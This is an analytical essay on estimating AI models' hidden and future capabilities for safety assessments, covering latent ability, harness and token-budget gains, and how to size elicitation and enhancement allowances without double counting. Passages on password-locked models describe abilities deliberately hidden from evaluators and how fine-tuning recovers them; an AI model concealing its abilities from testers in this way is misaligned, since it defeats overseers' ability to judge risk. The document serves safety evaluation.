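In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating new arithmetic questions. They also used saved copies of OLMo-2, an open model, from different stages of its original training. Early copies barely improved even when they rewarded correct answers. Later copies improved with these rewards but not much with random ones. Copies from the final stage, which used more carefully chosen data, sometimes improved a great deal with random rewards too.

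Two of the copies each scored 3.5% at the start. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A measured score can therefore be a poor guide to how close a model is to a much higher score.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier copy had already been trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the later one on 5 billion more. In the best of 16 runs, the later copy went from 13.5% to 80%, while the earlier one never exceeded 9.5%. Since both received the same information, the difference must have come from the models themselves.

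However, the best runs exaggerate the effect. The later copy gained only 4.5 points on average, and an attacker who trains 16 copies needs correct answers to score them against, or they can't tell which one reaches 80%.

Instructions in the prompt count as information too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and training with random rewards raised one copy's score from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. The copy never scored above 23% when they removed the instruction as well.

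They define a model's "reachability" as the highest average score that training could reach from its current state, given a budget and a set of permitted procedures. The procedures include what information the trainers may use and how they choose which result to keep. Reachability is very close to attainable capability.

### Abilities that researchers planted

In all these experiments, nobody knew beforehand what the model could do. Researchers can avoid this by hiding an ability themselves and then seeing which methods recover it.

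In an early study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover it completely. It could also recover abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover, including some hidden behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them.

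Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, used a training method called circuit breaking to make the ability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered it, but steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the more deeply hidden ability, so a team that tried only prompting and steering would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

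These results are encouraging for testers who can fine-tune, though a lock that researchers add in a short training run may be easier to remove than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. The hidden ability in both studies was also complete, but models may more often have the parts of an ability without ever having put them together.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, created that case with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu trained three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly by itself, but never showed them a problem that mixed the two. No model solved any of 150 mixed problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

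Qu then trained all three models with the same reinforcement learning, rewarding only completely correct solutions. Two still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 47.6% on a single attempt.

Gemma's results on its training problems explain the difference. Before training, it had solved 6 of 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one success in 20,000 attempts. Those few successes were enough for training to reinforce. The 9,600 attempts on the test problems had all failed, so a tester who relied on them would have given Gemma the same score as two models that went on to learn nothing.

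Qu helps reconcile the two sides of the debate on reinforcement learning by arguing that its effect depends on the state of the model when training starts. If correct solutions already appear fairly often, training mostly makes them more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found. If they are very rare, training can lead to solutions that the original model would almost never have produced. If they never appear during training, there is nothing to reward. The evidence comes from small models and toy tasks, and Qu notes that natural problems don't divide into parts as neatly as these tasks do.

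### Definitions of latent and absent ability

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proposed a formal definition of capability in April. A model has a capability if its average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. A capability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. They also call a capability "atomic" if further training improves the score by no more than a small amount ε, and "non-atomic" otherwise.

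Experiments by Balasubramanian and colleagues show how hard it is to keep their categories of latent and non-atomic capabilities apart. They compared the internal activity of a small Qwen3 model before and after its later training, then added the difference to the activity of a larger Qwen3 model that had not received that training. The larger model's score on one mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for its trained version. The capability counts as non-atomic because training improved the score substantially. It also counts as latent because adding the difference raised the score without any training of the larger model. Balasubramanian and colleagues call their definitions "functionally incomplete" and suggest that a better definition would depend on how well researchers can isolate a capability inside the model.

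The definition also doesn't specify which prompts count. A prompt can be one sentence or a 200-page manual, and a model that succeeds only with the manual may have learned the task from it. For a hidden ability, the result can depend on what the tester knows. The programming ability in Hofstätter and colleagues' model is latent for a tester who knows the password, because a prompt brings it out. Without the password, the tester would need fine-tuning and so would have to call the same ability absent, although the researchers know that it is there.

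*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines latent competence more simply, as what the model can do "if prompted ideally". This definition covers all prompts, so there is no need to argue over which ones to include. But nobody can run the ideal prompt, so the paper measures latent competence with adapted versions of ordinary benchmarks, and the score depends on the prompts chosen.

### How much information did the technique supply?

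A tester who finds a new gain needs something more practical than these definitions. The experiments suggest asking how much information about the task the technique gave the model. If it supplied very little and the score rose a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already. If it supplied enough to teach the task, the gain says little about what was there before. (No published standard contains this test, which is a derivation from the studies above.)

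The information sometimes has a known upper limit. Choosing the best of 16 training runs supplies at most 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 16 options, and choosing the best of a million prompts supplies about 20 bits. Identifying one AIME answer takes about 10 bits, so a choice among a million prompts could supply the answers to at most two problems. If the chosen prompt raises the score on hundreds of new problems, it can't be doing so by supplying the answers.

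The limit applies only to the choice of prompt, so if somebody wrote a manual and included it among the million prompts, the manual's contents count as well.

| What the technique supplied | Example | What a large gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the task | More attempts, an opening word, random rewards | The ability was already within reach, if the test is free of memorised answers |
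| A general method | "Let's think step by step" | The same |
| A few examples | Fine-tuning on a handful of demonstrations | Probably the same, if they are too few to teach the task |
| Right-or-wrong feedback on many attempts | Reinforcement learning | It depends on how often the original model succeeded |
| Many complete solutions | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | Little, because the solutions could have taught the ability |
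| Facts or working parts | A search tool, a harness that answers by fixed rules | Some of the ability may belong to the tool |

A small number of examples can teach a model more than one might expect. In Qu's experiment, 100 worked examples of mixed problems, without any reinforcement learning, raised Gemma's success rate from zero to 54.8%. A second model reached 75.1% with 300 examples. So in the earlier case of the hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on 300 solved exercises, the small number of exercises doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The exercises might have revealed it, or they might have taught the model to combine skills it had only used separately.

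The tester can reduce this doubt by measuring the gain on problems unlike any in the examples, as Greenblatt and colleagues did when they checked abilities that their demonstrations didn't cover. The tester can also give the same help to a model that seems to lack the ability, such as an earlier version or a smaller model from the same family. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one or two problems improved a small Qwen model on a range of mathematics tests. One problem can hardly teach mathematics, so the model seems to have had the ability already. Shao and colleagues tried the same method on other model families and found that it often had no effect, which strengthens the case that the gain depended on something already in the Qwen models.

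Tools need separate treatment because they can supply facts that no amount of reasoning would produce. In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) proves a simple version of this: if two equally common situations look identical to a system but call for opposite answers, extra computation can't raise its accuracy above 50%. For example, an attacker's model can't work out which version of a program a server is running if nothing it has seen depends on the version. A scanner that reports the version would change what the model can do, but a larger token budget would not. Liu also points out that the same search tool can add information by finding a new document, or only help the model use the documents it already has by sorting through them.

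A hint's size in bits doesn't measure how important its information is. For a broad skill such as arithmetic, a short hint can't contain the answers to every problem. But a dangerous ability may consist of exploiting one particular flaw, and the name of the faulty function might then be most of the solution. On narrower tasks, success after a short hint is therefore weaker evidence that the model already had the ability.

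A success shows that the model could reach the ability with the help it received, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the ability was absent. The testers may have made too few attempts, used the wrong method, or looked for the ability in the wrong form. Qu trained some models on only one of the two operations and then on 300 examples of mixed problems. These models almost always failed when asked to perform the second operation by itself, but they sometimes used it correctly in the middle of a longer solution, so testing the operation alone would have missed the ability.

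An ability can also be latent and still belong in the allowance for post-release enhancement. Suppose a model succeeds once in 20,000 attempts at a task where checking an answer takes a week in a laboratory. An attacker with 100 attempts has a 0.5% chance of producing a correct answer, and can't use reinforcement learning without a quick way to score the results. If someone releases a program a year later that checks answers in seconds, training becomes practical and the success rate may rise sharply. The ability was in the weights on the day of the assessment, so the weights rule would count the gain from sampling more answers as shortfall. But no attacker within the reference point could have used the ability then, so the forecasters need to include it in their allowance.

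## Sizing each allowance without using the same gain twice

A reference point determines which gains belong in each allowance, but the assessor still has to estimate how large those gains are. Few assessors can measure every gain themselves, so they will often use figures from published experiments.

Every published gain is the difference between a *baseline*, the set-up the researchers started from, and an *endpoint*, the set-up they compared it with. Each set-up includes a model version, a harness, a token budget, a number of attempts and a set of tasks. An assessor can use a figure in the shortfall allowance without adjustment if its baseline matches the assessor's own test and its endpoint matches the reference point. For the enhancement allowance, the baseline has to match the reference point, and the endpoint has to match what people will be able to do by the end of the period the allowance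 covers.

Most published figures measure a gain that shares at most one endpoint, the start or the finish, with the allowance being sized. The assessor then has to remove the part of the gain that falls outside that allowance, or leave the figure out.

### METR's GPT-4 experiment

METR ran an experiment to help developers size the safety margin in its 2024 protocol. It tried several versions of GPT-4 in several harnesses on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering difficult science questions. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off. Three of the results matter most here:

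- The raw GPT-4, as it came out of pre-training, succeeded 5% of the time (±2 points) in a basic harness.
- The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time (±6) in the same harness.
- The June version succeeded 38% of the time (±6) in METR's best harness. This had more tools, and at each step it generated eight possible actions and took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings.

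The step from 5% to 30% came from OpenAI's further training. It was about as large as the gain from swapping GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4 in METR's best harness, so it is tempting to borrow. Which allowance it belongs in depends on the version that the assessor tested:

- **The raw model.** The gain is shortfall if the reference point includes training a model to follow instructions, which OpenAI had described publicly in 2022.
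- **The March 2023 release.** Any improvement between March and June is post-release enhancement, because OpenAI updated a model that was already on sale. Any improvement before March is in the score already.
- **The June 2023 release.** The whole gain is in the score, so it belongs in neither allowance.

Assessors today usually test a model that has had most of its training. If they add METR's 25 points to their score as a typical "elicitation gap", they count twice a gain that their score already includes.

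The step from 30% to 38% is closer to what an assessor of a finished model needs. The gain counts as shortfall if the testers used a basic harness and the reference point includes the better one, and as enhancement if people only built the better one later. But the difference was not statistically significant. If we treat the two margins of error as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR doesn't give this range, and it is approximate because both set-ups ran on the same tasks. Entering 8 points would claim too much precision, but entering zero would also be a mistake, since failing to detect a gain is weak evidence that there was none.

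METR lists reasons its estimates could be too high or too low. It chose some groups of tasks only after checking that a newer model could do at least a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences. It also spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the raw model, so the 5% baseline is probably too low. But the estimates could also understate the possible gains, because METR could only fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's limited public service and its tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, where developers may have left more easy improvements unmade.

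METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably came from a different pre-training run, so any gain would have combined the effects of better elicitation and a better model. Assessors often forget this source of error.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points on one test are hard to compare with points on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted the gains in their 2023 survey into training compute. Their measure, the *compute-equivalent gain*, has four steps:

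1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training compute when it uses the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues had only other people's results, so they usually looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. For example, the version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights scored higher on GSM8K when given step-by-step examples than the 540-billion version did without them. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times the compute, and the technique was worth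 at least that much.

The survey's overall results are above 5 for most techniques and above 20 for some, but the result for a single technique can vary widely between tasks. Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine scored more than 20 on mathematics but about 1, meaning no gain, on translation. The survey also uses the highest figure for each test unless there was a specific reason to reject it.

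In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the value of step-by-step reasoning with newer models and got only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. (An eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.) They thought the new estimates were lower because the newer tests were less mathematical and because the largest PaLM models had been trained on too little text for their size, which had made extra compute look less useful than it was.

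The baselines in the survey also differ from row to row. Having a second model, called a verifier, pick the best of 100 solutions on a mathematics test was worth more than a 26-fold increase in pre-training, compared with using no verifier. A later technique trains the verifier on human judgments of every step in a solution instead of only the final answer, and was worth about an 8-fold increase compared with the older kind of verifier. The 8-fold figure is an estimate from test scores. The new training raised the score by 8 points, while 200 times as much pre-training had raised it by 20, and 200^(8/20) is about 8.

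Suppose that the reference point includes the older verifier and someone publishes the newer one a year later. The factor of 8 can then go directly into the enhancement allowance. But if the testers used no verifier, their shortfall allowance has to cover the step from none to the older kind, or neither allowance will. And if the forecasters measure the newer verifier against a bare model, they might get something like 26 × 8, or 208, which includes the shortfall. (The two figures come from different studies, so the multiplication is only illustrative.)

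The contrast is even bigger for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that solves programming problems by writing thousands of candidate programs. Six improvements to how it learned and chose its answers were together worth about 6. Raising the number of candidates from 1,000 to 1 million was worth more than 100, but only with the other improvements already in place. If the reference point allows 1,000 candidates, the gain from raising that number falls outside the shortfall allowance. It could enter the enhancement allowance later if attackers become able to afford a million candidates.

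Some reported gains include others. The survey lists a gain of more than 67 on two mathematics tests from fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Its next row lists a gain of more than 2,000 from combining the same fine-tuning with taking the model's most common answer. An assessor who multiplies the two figures counts the fine-tuning twice.

### "Five to twenty times"

Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best enhancements available and that developers leave a buffer for later ones. But they don't divide their survey's figures between these two allowances, and others have since used much the same numbers for each.

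AISI reports that elicitation techniques can bring improvements comparable to using five to twenty times more training compute. It attributes this to "research" without naming a study. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the same range, citing Davidson and colleagues and a study of the trade-off between training and inference compute. AISI's figure probably also goes back to the survey by Davidson and colleagues.

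Heim and Koessler also discuss rules that apply to models above a certain amount of training compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Again citing the survey by Davidson and colleagues, they suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for future improvements in post-training enhancements.

The original figures, "above 5" and "above 20", were mostly lower bounds, so the 20 in "five to twenty times" was never a maximum. The range also leaves out the appendix's much smaller figures for one of the most familiar techniques. It omits the baselines too, so readers can't tell whether the starting model had a verifier, a harness or even a decent prompt.

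Suppose one assessor takes a factor of 10 for elicitation from AISI's range and another factor of 10 for future enhancements from Heim and Koessler. The combined allowance is a factor of 100, so if the danger threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the assessor would start applying restrictions at 10²⁴. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ as "very cautious", because it would cover models below the frontier. They also report that the compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 10 corresponds to about 20 months of growth and a factor of 100 to about 40.

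Using a factor of 10 twice would not be double counting if techniques invented after a test turned out to add another factor of 10 on top of everything known today. The survey can't show this, because it compares models with and without techniques that already existed in 2023. If both factors are based on those techniques, both count the gains from step-by-step reasoning, tools and verifiers.

Heim and Koessler mostly avoid this double counting. They argue that regulators should base a compute threshold on enhanced systems such as ChatGPT rather than on the underlying pre-trained models. The threshold then accounts for existing techniques, and the buffer covers only future ones. An assessor who adds AISI's range to such a threshold counts the existing techniques twice. Heim and Koessler also doubt that later enhancements will let a model catch up with successors trained with orders of magnitude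 more compute, which is a reason to limit the buffer.

### How much a better harness adds now

Measurements from 2026 are more useful for finished models, because they compare one working harness with another. They mostly find small differences.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between METR's own simple harnesses and two commercial coding agents. The comparison tests an objection METR has often heard, that its harnesses must understate what models can do because so much work has gone into commercial agents. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a METR harness that simply lets the model act, see the result and act again. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in a METR harness that proposes several actions and picks the best. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to gauge the uncertainty, Claude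 Code beat METR's harness 50.7% of the time and Codex did so 14.5% of the time.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed about the same share. No harness was consistently best. Liu and Han also made twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses on about 445 problems, using four of the models. In eight of the twelve, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

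Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, scoring 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was another, scoring 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems. So an assessor can't apply the harness effect measured on one model to another, even if the average effect across many models is close to zero.

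Some reported gaps are larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, and cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on another test. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores for the older GPT-4o that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness.

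Some of these gaps are probably real, but Liu and Han give two reasons for caution. Nearly all such comparisons use a single run for each combination, and ten runs of one unchanged set-up can differ by up to 6 points. The baseline may also be faulty. In one study they cite, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gain belongs in the shortfall allowance only if the assessor's own harness has the same fault. Similarly, in METR's GPT-4 experiment, two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's most basic one with the same model.

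Harness gains also overlap with gains from repeated attempts. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 in three harnesses on long AI research tasks. No model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores over three attempts varied more, and Kimi's rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own developer's harness. The better harness mostly made Kimi more consistent. An attacker who can try three times and keep the best result already has most of the benefit of the better harness, so an assessor who has allowed for repeated attempts should not add the whole 0.055 as well.

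The harness also affects what a fixed budget buys. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If the reference point limits spending, a harness that uses far fewer tokens leaves room for many more attempts.

The most relevant evidence for the enhancement allowance would come from testing a single model while people improve the harness around it. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that did this with 35 consecutive releases of one harness. The later releases brought no significant gain in score but nearly doubled the number of tokens used. However, the study covered only one harness and started from a baseline that was already good.

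All of this favours a small harness allowance for a strong model that the assessor has tested in a decent harness on programming tasks, but not for a model tested without a harness. On a different kind of task, GPT-5.4-mini started without a harness and made large gains with harnesses written by stronger models.

### How much a larger token budget adds

For cybersecurity, increasing the token budget matters much more than choosing between good harnesses. The gain from a larger budget depends heavily on the baseline, as two figures from AISI's researchers show.

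AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering tests, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of only 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points on the same tests, but they started from the upper end of what published evaluations typically allow, about 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and 7.3 million for TerminalBench. Both results can be right because most of the improvement comes below those budgets. An assessor who stopped at 1 million tokens needs AISI's figure. Adding 25% to a SWE-Bench Pro score obtained with 16 million tokens would count the same gain twice.

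In tests by McFadyen and colleagues on Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 points when it wasn't. An assessor should use the 15.5-point figure only for an attacker who would get such feedback.

In cybersecurity, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Those runs cost around $10 on average and at most $60. Almost any attacker in a serious threat model could pay that, so the gain will usually count as elicitation shortfall. On larger simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

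AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, where testing stopped, so the published gain is a lower bound for anyone whose reference point allows a larger token budget.

Some low baselines are deliberate. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in a simple harness when it estimates their time horizon, the length of cybersecurity task they can manage. The limit makes models easier to compare, and without it recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI says the resulting figure understates what models can do. It is fine for tracking progress, but an assessor who compares it with a danger threshold needs a large shortfall allowance.

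Gains in cybersecurity may not carry over to other fields. In the comparison with Claude Code, METR worried that 8 million tokens might have been too few, so it gave Opus 4.5 four times as many. The model's time horizon on METR's tasks barely changed.

The budget is also hard to separate from the harness. To make use of 50 million tokens, AISI's models needed software that summarised their earlier work when they ran out of room. AISI can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the model. An assessor who adds AISI's gain for the budget and another for better memory may therefore count the gain from those summaries twice.

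*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. At that rate, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is equivalent to using 10^(log₁₀ 20 ÷ 1.4), or about 8.5, times as much training compute. The rate varies between tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but the larger token budget alone gives a figure within the five-to-twenty range. An assessor who has already allowed for the budget shouldn't add "five to twenty times" for elicitation as well.

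### A worksheet

The simplest way to avoid counting the same gain twice is to write down the start and end points each figure covers before multiplying. The worksheet below is derived from the cases above and is not a published standard.

In this example, a team tests a model on cybersecurity tasks, using a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task. The model completes tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours. The reference point allows 50 million tokens per task and any public harness. The enhancement allowance covers the following year. The model and the last row are invented, and the other figures come from the sources above.

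| Source of the figure | Baseline | Endpoint | Allowance | Part to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's time horizons for frontier models, which rise from 2 hours to 14 | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Shortfall, a factor of 7 | None |
| AISI's simulated networks, with gains of up to 59% | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens | None for now | Everything up to 50 million tokens, which the first row covers; the rest is beyond the reference point |
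| METR's harness comparison, with no clear difference | METR's own harnesses | Claude Code and Codex | Shortfall, a factor of 1 | None |
| "Five to twenty times" | Not stated | Not stated | None | All of it |
| Looking back at an older model, which improved by a factor of 10.5 | Its original score with 2.5 million tokens | The best result a year later | Enhancement, a factor of 1.5 | A factor of 7 from larger token budgets |

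The total is 2 × 7 × 1.5 = 21 hours.

The last row needs the most work. The older model's improvement by a factor of 10.5 includes the gain from longer runs, which were already possible on the day of its test. If longer runs alone gave a factor of 7, only 10.5 ÷ 7 = 1.5 is left for new methods. To measure the factor for longer runs, the team would have to rerun the older model with its original harness and 50 million tokens. If it used 10.5 without dividing out that factor, the total would be 2 × 7 × 10.5 = 147 hours.

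The harness row doesn't change the total, but it is worth keeping because it records that somebody checked. It is also the weakest row, since METR's comparison involved other models and mostly different tasks. The team could replace it by running its own model in a second harness, with repeats, but that would take many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and that detecting a difference of 5 points four times out of five takes about 445 tasks.

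The second row is the most likely to change. If prices fall far enough during the year for attackers to use 100 million tokens per task, the gain beyond 50 million moves into the enhancement allowance. The team would then need to measure that gain from a baseline of 50 million tokens, because the 59% figure uses a baseline of 10 million.

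## Using one allowance with an expiry date

Most of the work in the worksheet went into separating out 7 for longer runs and 1.5 for new methods from an older model's improvement of 10.5. An assessor can skip that step by using a single allowance for the whole gap between the measured score and the best score a stated attacker could reach by a stated date, whatever the reason for the gain. The allowance expires on that date, and the developer has to test the model again.

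The team in the worksheet example would multiply its score of 2 hours by 10.5 and get 21 hours, the same total as before. The single factor is A₁ ÷ S in the earlier notation. No allowance has to end or begin at A₀, so a mismatch between E and B can't cause an error. The hindsight figure that caused an overlap in the four-hour example is correct here because the assessor applies it only once.

That figure still has to come from tests like the new one. The factor of 10.5 would be too high for a score obtained with 50 million tokens, because that score already includes the gain from longer runs. A single allowance can also still double count a margin already built into the danger threshold.

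### Why the allowance has to expire

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues for retesting. Elicitation puts an upper limit on what attackers can do only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled, so if they can't get anything dangerous out of the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

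This reasoning works only while the model and the conditions around it stay fixed. Once other researchers publish better harnesses and fine-tuning methods, the terrorists can use them too and might achieve more than the contractors did. Hiring more contractors wouldn't solve the problem, since they would have to match "the entirety of the ML [machine learning] research community".

Redwood Research suggests either forecasting the improvements or monitoring them by repeating the tests as methods advance. When the contractors test again, they can read the same new papers as the terrorists, so the comparison is fair again. An allowance with an expiry date combines the two, because a forecast covers the months until the next test, when a new measurement replaces it. But monitoring helps only if the software stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad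 result.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for approving AI systems. A developer would argue that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", and would need a new assessment to extend the window. Auditors would keep checking in the meantime and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the argument. The expiry date is therefore best treated as the latest date for a new test. A major new technique or a theft of the weights should end the allowance early.

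### METR's six-month bound

METR used something close to a single allowance in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models were growing, and projected the horizon forward. Its worst case was the 97.5th percentile of these projections, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

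The factor of 5 covers uncertainty about the score as well as growth. Even at a doubling every four months, the faster of the two trends METR considered, six months of growth would give a factor of only 2.8. METR didn't have to divide the rest between its possible causes, because it only had to judge whether the total was high enough to be dangerous. It concluded that, for the risks it was assessing, a horizon below 20 hours was not high enough.

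This example only partly fits the single-allowance approach. The bound covers further models that OpenAI might develop, so it is too broad for one released model. METR also looked for missed ability separately, by trying other harnesses and allowing up to 32 million tokens per attempt. When it left out seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes, a change it judged too small to affect its conclusion. The projection excludes sudden breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power, so it is a worst case only if past trends continue.

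METR had earlier reached a similar conclusion about further development after testing GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. For the new assessment, it started the projection from the new model's score instead of extending its earlier projection by six months. An assessor who re-tests a single model should likewise start from the new score.

### What changes at a re-test

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 March and measures the length of task it can manage at 4 hours. For simplicity, assume that the test missed nothing and that better methods then increase this length by 0.1 doublings a month (an invented rate). Over six months that is 0.6 doublings, a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The allowance brings the estimate for 1 September to about 6 hours.

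On 1 September, the testers use the prompts and harnesses published since March and measure 6 hours. The reference point has moved from March to September, so leaving out a prompt from June would now cause an elicitation shortfall, although that prompt was a post-release enhancement relative to the March test. The new score includes the gains that the old allowance was for, so the developer must cancel that allowance and start another.

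The right estimate for the following March is 6 × 1.5 = 9 hours. Whether the developer gets it depends on how the testers ran the September test and on what happens to the old allowance:

| Methods used in September | Old allowance | Calculation | Estimate for next March |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Cancelled | 6 × 1.5 | 9 hours |
| New methods | Kept | 6 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 13.5 hours (counts six months twice) |
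| March methods only | Cancelled | 4 × 1.5 | 6 hours (leaves out six months) |
| March methods only | Kept | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 9 hours |

A developer who applies the allowance by lowering the danger threshold can easily keep an old allowance by mistake, because somebody has to remember to raise the threshold again before lowering it for the next period. If nobody ever raised it, six expired allowances would be in force after three years, and together they would make the estimate about 12 times too high.

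The opposite mistake is to cancel the allowance after testers have only repeated the old test. The developer should cancel it only for the gains the new test could detect. If the testers tried new prompts and harnesses but not new ways of fine-tuning, the next allowance must still cover the improvement from fine-tuning since March.

### How long the allowance should last

An allowance has to last until the next result is ready, which can be later than the date when testing is due. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), six months of accumulated improvements triggered a new assessment, which the company aimed to finish within about another month. At 0.1 doublings a month, seven months requires a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.5 for six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives each Risk Report a "coverage date" up to 30 days before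 publication. The next report can come six months after publication, so the information in the previous one may be seven months old by then. An allowance should therefore start on the date of the test rather than the date of the report.

A shorter period leaves less to forecast but gives testers less time. In its first year with a safety policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, having used the delay to improve its elicitation. It then changed the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. (The EU Code also has a six-month cycle for some report updates.)

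At the invented growth rate, lengthening the interval from three months to six raises the allowance from a factor of 1.23 to 1.52, multiplying it by about 1.23. If a rushed test gives 4 hours, the longer interval reduces the total allowance needed only if a careful test would give more than about 4.9 hours. A difference that large is plausible for a company that had left step-by-step prompting out of some evaluations, but much less plausible for one with a good automated test that takes a weekend.

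### Models that anyone can download

A six-month allowance makes sense for a model on the developer's own servers because the developer can act on the next test result. It can add safeguards, close a fine-tuning service or, as Anthropic planned for extreme cases, replace the model with a less capable one. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them or limit how they're used. It might still use a new test to warn defenders or guide the next release, but the test can't end this model's allowance.

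Clymer and colleagues therefore say that developers can rely on monitoring progress in harnesses only if the model's weights are secure. Otherwise, developers need a margin large enough that such progress is unlikely to make the model dangerous.

Suppose the developer decides that a downloadable model could matter for 36 months. At 0.1 doublings a month, that is 3.6 doublings, or a factor of about 12. The model that scored 4 hours gets an estimate of about 49 hours instead of 6. With a danger threshold of 16 hours, a hosted model could pass with a score of up to about 10 hours 30 minutes, and a downloadable one with up to about 1 hour 20 minutes.

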